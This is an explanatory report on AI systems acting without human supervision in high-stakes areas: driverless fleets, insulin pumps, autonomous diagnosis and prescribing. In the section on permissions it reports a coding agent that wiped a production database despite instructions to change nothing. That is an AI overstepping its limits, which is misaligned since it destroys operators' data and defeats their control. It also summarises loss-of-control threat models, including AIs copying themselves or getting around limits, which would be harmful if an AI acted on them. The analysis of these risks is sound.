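# Where AI systems act without human supervision in high-stakes domains

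## What does it mean for an AI system to act without human supervision?

In the strict sense, an AI system acts without human supervision when its output takes effect and nobody is in a position to stop it. Software already drives cars, renews prescriptions, trades securities and alters other live software under these conditions or close to them. Most real arrangements are less clear-cut. A person may have to approve every action or only the large ones, or may watch a screen with a stop button within reach. Baum and Laux (2026) complain in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers use the same few phrases for quite different arrangements.

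### Advice, action and the nurse at the pump

A model that calculates a drug dose and shows it on a screen is giving advice, and a wrong dose harms the patient only if somebody acts on it. If the same model is connected to an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a vein, a wrong dose can harm the patient without anyone acting on it, even though the model is no less accurate than before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, makes the same distinction between text, which people can review before using, and systems that act, which can do harm "with no opportunity for human intervention".

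Suppose a hospital tries three versions of the pump. The first proposes a dose and stays off until a nurse confirms it. That nurse is a *human in the loop*, because each action needs a person's approval before it takes effect. The second gives the dose after two minutes unless the nurse objects. Here the nurse is a *human on the loop*, someone who watches a system run by itself and can stop it. The third gives the dose without waiting for the nurse, who may read about it in the chart later but is *out of the loop* for that dose.

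The quickest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the nurse leaves the room. With a human in the loop, the patient gets no drug, while under the other two arrangements the drug is given anyway. Baum and Laux base their definitions on this difference, calling an approval requirement a gate and a chance to veto a switch. They point out that a widely used scale of automation treats the change from one to the other as just another step: at level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object. On a busy ward, a nurse who doesn't respond in time can delay a dose at level 5, but may let a wrong dose through at level 6.

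Requiring human approval is not always safer, because a late dose can also kill. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) assign full automation to jobs that people are too slow to do, such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds. Their condition is that the engineering around the system must keep it safe without human help.

Two arrangements provide less supervision than they appear to. A nurse who has to sign off every dose is in the loop even if the signature has become a reflex, but the signature may not catch errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. The second arrangement is a manager who reads the pump's log every Friday. Baum and Laux count this as a delayed form of being on the loop, since the manager can adjust how the system behaves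 the following week. But the manager cannot undo a dose given on Tuesday, so the human was out of the loop for the patient who received it.

One machine can also fall at several points on the scale at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm a lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. The driver may have set the braking sensitivity beforehand, which they treat as a third, anticipatory kind of human control. That is real control over the system, but it doesn't let anyone stop a particular instance of braking, so by the test of who could intervene, the driver is out of the loop when the car brakes.

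Human supervision of actions involving money and data is usually graded in the same way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person directs and approves every step. At the second, the software needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying out more than a preset amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though somebody may audit its actions afterwards. A company operating at the third level can truthfully say that a human approves payments, even if most of its payments go out with no human involved. The question of whether there is a human in the loop therefore has to be asked about each action rather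 than the system as a whole.

### Fixed rules, learned systems and agents

Machines such as thermostats and circuit breakers have long acted without supervision, but what engineers can know about such devices in advance has changed.

Traditional automation follows rules that a person wrote down. For example, a pump's motor stops if the pressure sensor reads above a set value. The rule may be bad, or the designers may have forgotten a case, but an inspector can read the rule, judge whether it is right, and test the device against it.

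A *narrow system* built with machine learning does one job, such as driving or trading, and its developers fit it to examples instead of writing its rules. It works well on cases that resemble those examples. On unfamiliar inputs it can fail, sometimes because of changes that would not trouble a person. Bengio and colleagues cite image classifiers that go wrong when the background lighting shifts. A dosing model fitted to adult records might produce a dose for a small child that looks ordinary but is wrong. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, automated systems in infrastructure that meet conditions for which they have no adequate rule may do nothing, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. An inspector therefore needs to know how closely the conditions of use resemble the conditions of training. This is much harder to check than a written rule because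 nobody has seen the cases that matter most.

An *AI agent* raises a different difficulty because it can take steps that its designers never thought of. It consists of a general-purpose model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, and tools that let it run code, send messages or make payments. The user states a goal, and the agent chooses the steps. For example, if an agent with access to a hospital ward's computers is asked to keep a patient's blood pressure stable, it could change the dose of a drug, order another drug, or widen the limits on an alarm that keeps going off.

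Mitchell and colleagues describe how this changes the overseer's job. With a conventional predictive system, a person checks one output, such as a risk score. With a chatbot, the person must judge open-ended text that often has no single right answer. With an agent, intermediate actions arrive faster than anyone can properly review them. They argue that testing beforehand does not make up for this, because developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions and failures. Thorough testing of long sequences also costs more than most organisations that use agents can afford.

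That argument is sound, but it can make agents seem less limited than they are. Someone can usually list an agent's tools, even though nobody can list every sequence of actions it might take. IMDA separates an agent's *action-space*, meaning the systems it can reach and whether it may change them or only read them, from its *autonomy*, meaning how freely it chooses its steps. A highly autonomous agent with read-only access can do little direct damage. The hard case is what IMDA calls a computer use agent, which operates a computer and browser as a person would. It can take any action a person at that keyboard could, so listing its tools rules out very little.

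### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety lab Apollo Research, offers a related way of describing what surrounds an AI system. Researchers disagree about which abilities or tendencies would allow a model to escape human control, and about how much of each would be dangerous. Stix and colleagues wanted something governments could act on immediately, so they focused on three things outside the model that an official or a hospital manager can inspect.

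The *deployment context* is what the system is used for and the setting in which it runs. For example, an AI that transcribes old documents in a defence archive and an AI in a live targeting system both run in a military setting, but only the targeting system is in a *high-stakes context*. A context is high-stakes when a malfunction would have severe effects and the surroundings are complex and leave little time to respond, so that one failure easily sets off others. A malfunction does not have to be more likely there than elsewhere.

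*Affordances* are what the system can technically do with its tools and connections. An AI without an email connection cannot send email, however well it writes. *Permissions* are what the people in charge authorise it to do. A system can have either one without the other. An AI may be able to open a social media site and read posts there but not be authorised to publish any, or it may be authorised to publish but have no access to the site.

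For the pump, the context is dosing on a hospital ward, the affordance is the cable or network link to the motor, and the permission might be a range of doses the model may set. Cutting the link makes an overdose by that route impossible, but narrowing the permitted range does so only if something enforces it. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The agent had no permission to change the data, but it still had the affordance because the instruction was only text and did not block its access.

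Bengio and colleagues adopted the scheme in 2026, calling it the "deployment environment" and using slightly different headings: how critical the connected systems are, what access the AI has, and what permissions it has. They treat the environment as one of three conditions for a severe loss of control, along with sufficient capabilities and a tendency to use them harmfully. They note that an AI with access to cloud computing infrastructure has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Their use of the scheme is not independent confirmation, since they cite the *Playbook* as their source and its lead author, Charlotte Stix, belonged to their writing group. But the scheme is a set of distinctions, so its value depends on whether it sorts cases usefully.

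Stix and colleagues advise granting a system only the affordances and permissions a task needs. The main weakness of this approach, which they acknowledge, is that every restriction also makes the system less useful. They expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen the limits over time, and they allow that much more capable systems might persuade people to loosen them or find a way around them.

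### Five questions for every domain

Cars, benefit offices and power stations have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable:

1. What may the AI do alone?
2. How fast does the action take effect?
3. Can anyone undo it?
4. How much can one fault reach?
5. Which independent limits remain?

Regulators and companies already use parts of this list. IMDA assesses the risk of an agent's actions by their scope, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy, and it kept those three factors in a later version of its framework. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia describes a case study from that update, in which the company Dayos built an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos grades each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether human oversight is feasible. The agent resets passwords by itself because a mistaken reset does little harm and is easy to reverse.

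A human on the loop can supervise an AI system only if it acts slowly enough for them to intervene. A two-minute window may be enough for a nurse at the bedside but not for one with eight other patients. Because human attention is scarce, where it goes should depend on which actions can be reversed. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on software agents, recommends putting the human check on the step that cannot be reversed and leaving routine steps alone.

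A fault can have wide effects in two ways. In a *correlated failure*, many copies of a system go wrong together because they share a model, an update or some other dependency. For example, a mistake in a dosing model could recur at every bed that uses it, whereas a nurse's mistake harms one patient. Bengio and colleagues warn of correlated failures among agents built on the same underlying model, though they add that evidence of them in deployed systems is still limited. In a *cascade*, each failure overloads the next part of the chain or feeds it false information. In IMDA's example, one agent invents an inventory figure, and the agents downstream order far too much or too little stock. Sharma and Pursiainen observe that cascades are worse when they start in electricity or communications, because so many other services depend on them.

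An *independent limit* is a safeguard that works whatever the AI outputs. A pump that physically cannot exceed a certain flow rate has one, and so does a pump whose syringe holds less than a lethal amount. Sharma and Pursiainen find the idea in an international technical report on AI and functional safety, which covers using non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls, and in the European Union's AI Act, which calls where relevant for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. An instruction to the model to be careful is not an independent limit. A second copy of the same model checking the first is not enough on its own either, since both may make the same mistake. Of the five questions, whether a system has an independent limit probably matters most where people are too slow to help. A system with a good mechanical limit and humans out of the loop can be safer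 than one that relies on a tired human.

### What counts as catastrophic

California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most advanced AI models enacted on 29 September 2025, uses numerical thresholds to define catastrophic risk. A risk meets the definition if it involves a single incident that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and a California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill gives the same figures.

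The legal definition is much narrower than the figures suggest. It covers only frontier models, which the law defines as broadly trained, general models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. This excludes nearly every driving system and trading algorithm. The model must also materially contribute to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by evading the control of its developer or user; or by acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An honest dosing error that killed 60 patients would probably not qualify. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, including much military use.

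The figures are more useful without the conditions, so from here on *catastrophic damage* means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident, whatever kind of AI system was involved. Any such threshold is partly a convention, but Stix and colleagues use a similar one. They took it from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which set $1 billion as the loss at which a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The phrase "one incident" is harder to pin down, and the California statute does not define it. A faulty update that reaches a thousand pumps in a night is surely one incident, but thousands of wrong decisions over several years may do as much harm without counting as one.

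*Society-wide harm* disables or sets back a whole society. At the extreme, it matches what US law calls a global catastrophic risk, an event able to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A crash that kills 60 people is catastrophic damage but not society-wide harm, because the country continues to function. The two kinds of harm differ greatly in scale. Stix and colleagues, who grade losses of control by severity and by how hard they are to halt, estimated the cost of twelve scenarios from the research literature. The least costly came to around $30 billion, about thirty times the California figure.

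Harm on that scale can begin without an accident. Bengio and colleagues distinguish AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control from what they call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that human control weakens through ordinary use. Counting deaths and dollars per incident would not measure passive loss of control.

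## Which vehicles drive with no human at the controls?

Thousands of taxis in the United States and China carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Some freight trucks in Texas have also run with the driver's seat empty, and a few metro lines have had no drivers for decades. Airliners and nearly all ships still carry crews. The taxis are the clearest case of a learned system, rather than written rules, making decisions in public that could kill someone within a second. They still depend on people in offices more than the word "driverless" suggests.

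### The levels of driving automation

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the driver has to watch the road throughout, which makes them a human on the loop. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 nobody needs to supervise as long as the car stays within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city. A Level 5 car would drive in all conditions, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that none exists.

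The levels describe who has to pay attention and indicate little about how well the car drives. Brand names can obscure a system's level. For example, Tesla sells private owners a system called "Full Self-Driving" that is Level 2 because it needs constant human supervision.

### Who runs driverless fleets

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the largest American fleet. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that it had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and was giving more than half a million paid rides a week. The report of a plan for 20,000 cars comes from unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the cars completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September, a record for the state. In the third quarter, 47.9% of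 the miles they drove there had no rider aboard.

Tesla started driverless rides in 2025 and remains much smaller. Its robotaxis hit trees, poles, buses and trucks in one month in Austin, Texas (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Tesla does not publish how far the cars drove, so outsiders cannot work out a crash rate.

Aurora, an American trucking company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 using Level 4 trucks with empty cabs. Within weeks, at the request of the trucks' manufacturer, Paccar, it put a person back in the driver's seat to observe but not drive. A loaded truck can weigh 36 tonnes and travels at motorway speed, so it needs far more road to stop than a taxi does. It also puts other road users in more danger if it stops in a lane of moving traffic.

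The biggest Chinese robotaxi service is Apollo Go, run by the search company Baidu. It gave 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025 and had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Pony.ai and WeRide run rival fleets.

### What remote assistants do

A Level 4 car makes almost all its own driving decisions, including its speed and when to change lanes, give way and brake. People in an office help when the car encounters something it cannot interpret. At Waymo, the car sends them a question, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes their answer as advice that the software can use or reject. These assistants do not steer the cars or monitor particular ones. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars.

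Nobody is on the loop while the car drives. When a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a schoolchild in Santa Monica, California, it braked by itself. The child reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote assistant phoned the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb. In some situations, though, the car waits for the assistant's answer before it moves, which puts the assistant in the loop, like a nurse who has to confirm a dose.

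Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies in February 2026 how often their cars need this help, and all seven declined to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office. Nearly all of them stressed that their assistants advise and do not drive, but Tesla said its staff can take control of a car remotely and drive it at up to 10 mph.

Markey's office also objected to delays in the connection. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds at the companies that reported them, and the office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A delay that long matters much less when a remote worker is answering a query from a stopped car than when they are steering a moving one, and the office concedes that no research has found the point at which delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Delay matters most for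 Tesla, whose staff can steer, but neither Tesla nor Aurora provided a figure.

Another dispute concerns where the assistants work. Axios reports in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* that about half of Waymo's are in the Philippines. Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo replied that network quality matters more than distance, although its own figures show a delay of 250 milliseconds from abroad, compared with 150 from within the United States.

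The companies all told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. A case from January 2026 is evidence against this. A Waymo car in Austin had stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant mistakenly answered "No", and the car acted on the answer, driving past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. There was no crash. Markey's office wondered whether the assistant lacked an American licence, but the NTSB says the assistant was in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff probably doesn't explain the error.

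According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Waymo had recalled its cars the month before because Texas officials counted at least 19 times that they had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. The cars share their software, so one update can correct such a mistake in all of them.

Since Markey's inquiry, some evidence of how often cars get help has come out through California's regulator. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 at which Waymo's remote team helped a car, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. At the fleet's February mileage, that is roughly one stop per car per day. The count may leave out requests that a car sends without stopping, and it covers one company in one state. Still, it suggests that Waymo's cars drive themselves nearly all the time, so it is somewhat unclear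 why the industry keeps the frequency of help secret.

### Do driverless cars crash less than people?

Waymo's cars almost certainly drive with no human at the controls on the kinds of road where researchers have compared them with human drivers. A fair comparison is difficult because, until 2025, the federal road safety regulator required companies to report even trivial contact, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported.

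Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the full version of the IIHS study, read every incident report that driverless-car companies filed from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, events off public roads and cases in which a human was driving, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. They judged that about 22% would have been reported, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. The Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities on the same broad types of road. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%.

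Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more driving and uses a different method. Waymo counts only crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. It takes the figures for human drivers from police records in the same areas and weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
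|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2021 to December 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% fewer | Not a headline figure |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | Not compared | 95% fewer |

The close agreement on injuries is reassuring because one of the two groups has no stake in Waymo's success. Their results aren't fully independent, though, since both rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

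A better objection to the injury figures is that many of the cars were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymo cars. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) tried to measure the effect across all operators. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure for driverless cars rose to 44% when Jang counted only those with people inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. That percentage cannot simply be subtracted from Waymo's 82%, because Jang measured how bad crashes were, not how often they happened. Empty cars also do little to explain the 68% reduction, which includes crashes that hurt nobody.

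The human average is in one sense a low bar, since it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept this and say that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a car "safe". They also judged subjectively which crashes were worth reporting. The cars' crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where there were very few crashes. Both comparisons leave out freeways, where speeds are higher.

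Deaths are the hardest outcome to assess. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in 50 million driverless miles, but the human rate in their data would predict only about one over that distance. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that proving safety across many environments will take billions of miles. Waymo answers that a large difference in a common outcome can be detected in far fewer miles. Both are right, because the miles driven so far are enough to assess injuries but not rare disasters.

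The comparison is possible only for Waymo. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage, while its competitors do not and no federal rule requires them to. Waymo's record is not evidence that a Tesla or Baidu car is safe.

### When a whole fleet stops

Crash rates also don't measure the harm a driverless car can do by standing still. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sends an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the reply.

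At about 5 pm these requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed down, and cars sat at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them. Waymo said some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays.

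*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Most of the incident reports came in between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, because refusing new passengers does not clear the cars off the road.

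SFMTA admits that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from the blackout's. But the 96% figure is a weak defence, because it does not distinguish two-minute stops from forty-minute ones. Data on the lengths and locations of the stops would resolve much of the uncertainty, but Waymo has claimed that this information is confidential.

This was a correlated failure, in which hundreds of cars with the same software met the same unusual condition and requested help from the same small group of people. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Stanford CIS noted that stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, which made the failure somewhat worse.

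Such a system can become overloaded suddenly, as an illustrative calculation shows. If 3,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, they send 25 requests a minute, well within the capacity of 70 assistants who each clear one a minute. If a blackout then causes 1,000 of the cars to ask every ten minutes, those cars send 100 requests a minute and the other 2,000 send about 17. The total of about 117 exceeds capacity, and the queue starts to grow by 47 cars a minute. It levels off because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again, but by then nearly 600 cars are standing still at any moment and an answer takes about eight minutes.

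Only the numbers of cars (3,000) and assistants (70) in this example are real. Judging by Hubbard's count of stops, the everyday rate of requests is probably much lower than the example assumes. The 1,000 cars in the blackout would still exceed the assistants' capacity by themselves, but the problem would be harder to notice beforehand because the same staff would look more than sufficient on a normal day.

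Waymo responded by adding an alert for sudden jumps in requests and a way to tell the cars that a whole district has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. This should prevent the same jam, but it also leaves the software to make more decisions without human help. If the software misjudges a dark junction in the next blackout, a person is less likely to catch the mistake. Given the crash record, this may well be the right tradeoff.

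On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on Wuhan's roads without any power cut, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), and local media reported that some passengers spent nearly two hours inside. The doors opened, but people were afraid to step out into fast traffic. Police reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting the stopped cars.

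The cause was still under investigation when these accounts appeared. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, says in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) that the cause was more likely a failed link between the cars and Baidu's central computers than a fault in the driving software. This fits the experience of one passenger, who heard a recorded voice in the car mention a "network issue" after half an hour. If Zhu is right, the shared dependency in Wuhan was a data connection, whereas in San Francisco it was a team of people. Zhu also said that cars in this situation should pull over. Several American companies told Markey that their cars are often designed to do so when they lose contact with an assistant.

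A few weeks later the Chinese government suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide, Gioino reports, citing Bloomberg. The United States had no federal law on driverless vehicles as of May 2026. San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow.

### Trains, ships and aircraft

Designers of driverless cars rely on the car stopping safely when it meets a situation it can't handle. Other types of vehicle differ in how well stopping works, and that difference largely explains which of them now run without drivers.

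A train is confined to its track and can nearly always stop safely. The metro in Lille, France, has run without drivers since 1983. On lines of this kind, one system drives the train, and a separate system that follows fixed rules applies the brakes if the train goes too fast or too far. No robotaxi has an independent limit of this sort. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs iron-ore trains more than two kilometres long with nobody aboard, while staff in Perth monitor them.

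Ships can stop too, but slowly, and they drift without power. They also need people to make repairs and fight fires. The *Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian container ship, entered service in 2022 with a crew aboard, although its owners intended it to sail without one.

Because an aircraft cannot stop until it lands, automation in large civilian aircraft works alongside pilots. Autopilots fly most of a typical airline journey and can land in fog, while two pilots supervise. In some small planes, Garmin's Autoland system can take full control and land if the pilot collapses.

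Pilots supervising automated flight software cannot always prevent a crash. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 189 and 157 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The software followed a written rule and did not use machine learning. Both crews had switches that could cut power to the motor the software was using, but neither regained control.

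## Which medical decisions are made without a clinician?

Insulin pumps set doses every few minutes without a doctor's approval, and a few devices diagnose diabetic eye disease on their own. Elsewhere in medicine, AI nearly always advises a clinician, who then decides. Utah is testing greater autonomy by letting software renew prescriptions and, since October 2026, write new ones. In its first pilot, a doctor was still approving every renewal seven months after launch.

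Machines made medical decisions alone long before machine learning. Implanted defibrillators, in use since 1980, shock the heart when they detect a deadly rhythm, even if the patient is alone. These devices follow written rules, and insulin pumps mostly do too.

### Insulin pumps that set their own dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too much insulin can kill within hours, and too little can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A closed-loop system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump and lets software set the dose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved the first one in 2016. Control-IQ, from the American company Tandem, works like this in its standard setting:

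1. A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level every five minutes.
2. The software predicts the level 30 minutes ahead, using recent readings and the insulin still active in the body.
3. If the prediction is above 160 milligrams per decilitre, the pump speeds up its steady trickle of insulin. Below 112.5 it slows the trickle, and below 70 it stops it.
4. If the prediction is above 180, the pump can add a larger dose, at most once an hour. It gives 60% of what the usual formula recommends.
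5. If half the user's normal daily total has gone in within two hours, the pump suspends delivery.

The caps in the last two steps still apply when the prediction is wrong, but they are also software. The hardware adds little protection, because a full cartridge holds up to 300 units of insulin, which is several days' supply for many users and could be a lethal dose.

Most automated insulin systems need the wearer to enter meals, because injected insulin acts too slowly to control a rise in blood sugar that has already begun. Alarms for high and low glucose let the wearer supervise the system while awake. At night, when many users value the pump most, a sleeping wearer can't supervise it unless an alarm wakes them.

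There is strong evidence that automated insulin dosing works. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) compared 112 people using Control-IQ, a closed-loop system, with 56 people using a sensor and pump without automatic dosing. The share of the day spent in the healthy glucose range rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the closed-loop group spent about 2.6 more hours a day in that range.

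Very little of the software that controls insulin pumps is learned from data. Engineers write equations for how insulin and glucose behave, and the software applies them to each new glucose reading. Some newer pumps adapt to their users. Omnipod 5 updates its estimate of a person's daily insulin needs when they change the pump, and the iLet starts from body weight alone and adjusts from there. Both change a few numbers within a structure that an inspector can read.

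The worst recent faults were outside the dosing equations. In 2024, a version of Tandem's iPhone app kept crashing and restarting, which drained pump batteries until the pumps shut down. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths. In November 2025, Abbott warned that about three million of its glucose sensors in the United States might give falsely low readings, which can lead a person or a pump to withhold insulin. Abbott had received reports worldwide of 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths that might be linked to the fault. Many people who use these sensors don't have automatic dosing, so the figures don't measure its danger. They do suggest that one bad production line could cause catastrophic damage, if harm spread over months counts as one incident.

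### Diagnosing eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic retinopathy in ordinary doctors' offices. It was the first device the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar does to the small vessels at the back of the eye. Treatment can usually save a patient's sight if somebody spots the damage early, but many people with diabetes skip the yearly eye exam.

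A staff member with a few hours' training takes two photographs of each eye. If the software detects "more than mild" retinopathy, it recommends that the patient see an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends returning in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

The device acts alone mainly when it finds nothing wrong, because a specialist examines everyone it refers. A false alarm therefore leads to an unnecessary appointment. A missed case is more serious, because no clinician looks at the photographs and the patient is not due back for a year.

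*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the authorisation. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, and compared the device's results with those of an expert reading centre that used more detailed images. Among the 819 participants whose data could be fully analysed, the device correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease (sensitivity) and 90.7% of those without it (specificity). Both figures exceeded the targets set in advance, 85% and 82.5% respectively.

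Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have retinopathy. At those rates, the device refers 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 84 patients without it, so roughly half of its referrals are false alarms. Of the 829 or so patients it sends home, about one in 65 has retinopathy. That compares well with no screening, which is the realistic alternative for many of them. In a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) found that everyone offered the AI exam on the spot completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye clinic had an exam within six months.

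By 2024 the FDA had authorised two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Doctors were slow to use any of them. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for AI screening for diabetic retinopathy up to mid-2023, although about 38 million Americans have diabetes.

### Signing off normal X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It checks each scan for 75 kinds of abnormality and writes the final report if it rules them all out with high confidence. Every other scan goes to a radiologist. The European Union certified it in 2022. American clearances for X-ray software have generally covered more limited tasks, such as moving urgent scans up the queue.

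In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists had already labelled the X-rays. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal scans (99.1%), but it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, which would have reduced radiologists' total workload by less than 8%.

Despite the 99.1% figure, 10 of the 130 scans that ChestLink would have signed off as normal, about one in 13, were abnormal. Only one of the ten was critical. The radiologists who originally reported the scans did worse by the same standard, mentioning an abnormality in 72% of the abnormal cases, though working radiologists may leave out minor findings on purpose. The study used past scans and did not affect anyone's care.

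### Utah's prescription renewals

The Utah pilots let a chatbot make a decision that the law reserves for licensed prescribers. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend rules for companies testing AI. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, which offers chatbot consultations and video visits with doctors. When the service launched, a doctor had to check each prescription renewal before it went to a pharmacy, although Fortune (2026) reported that AI was prescribing with "no doctor required".

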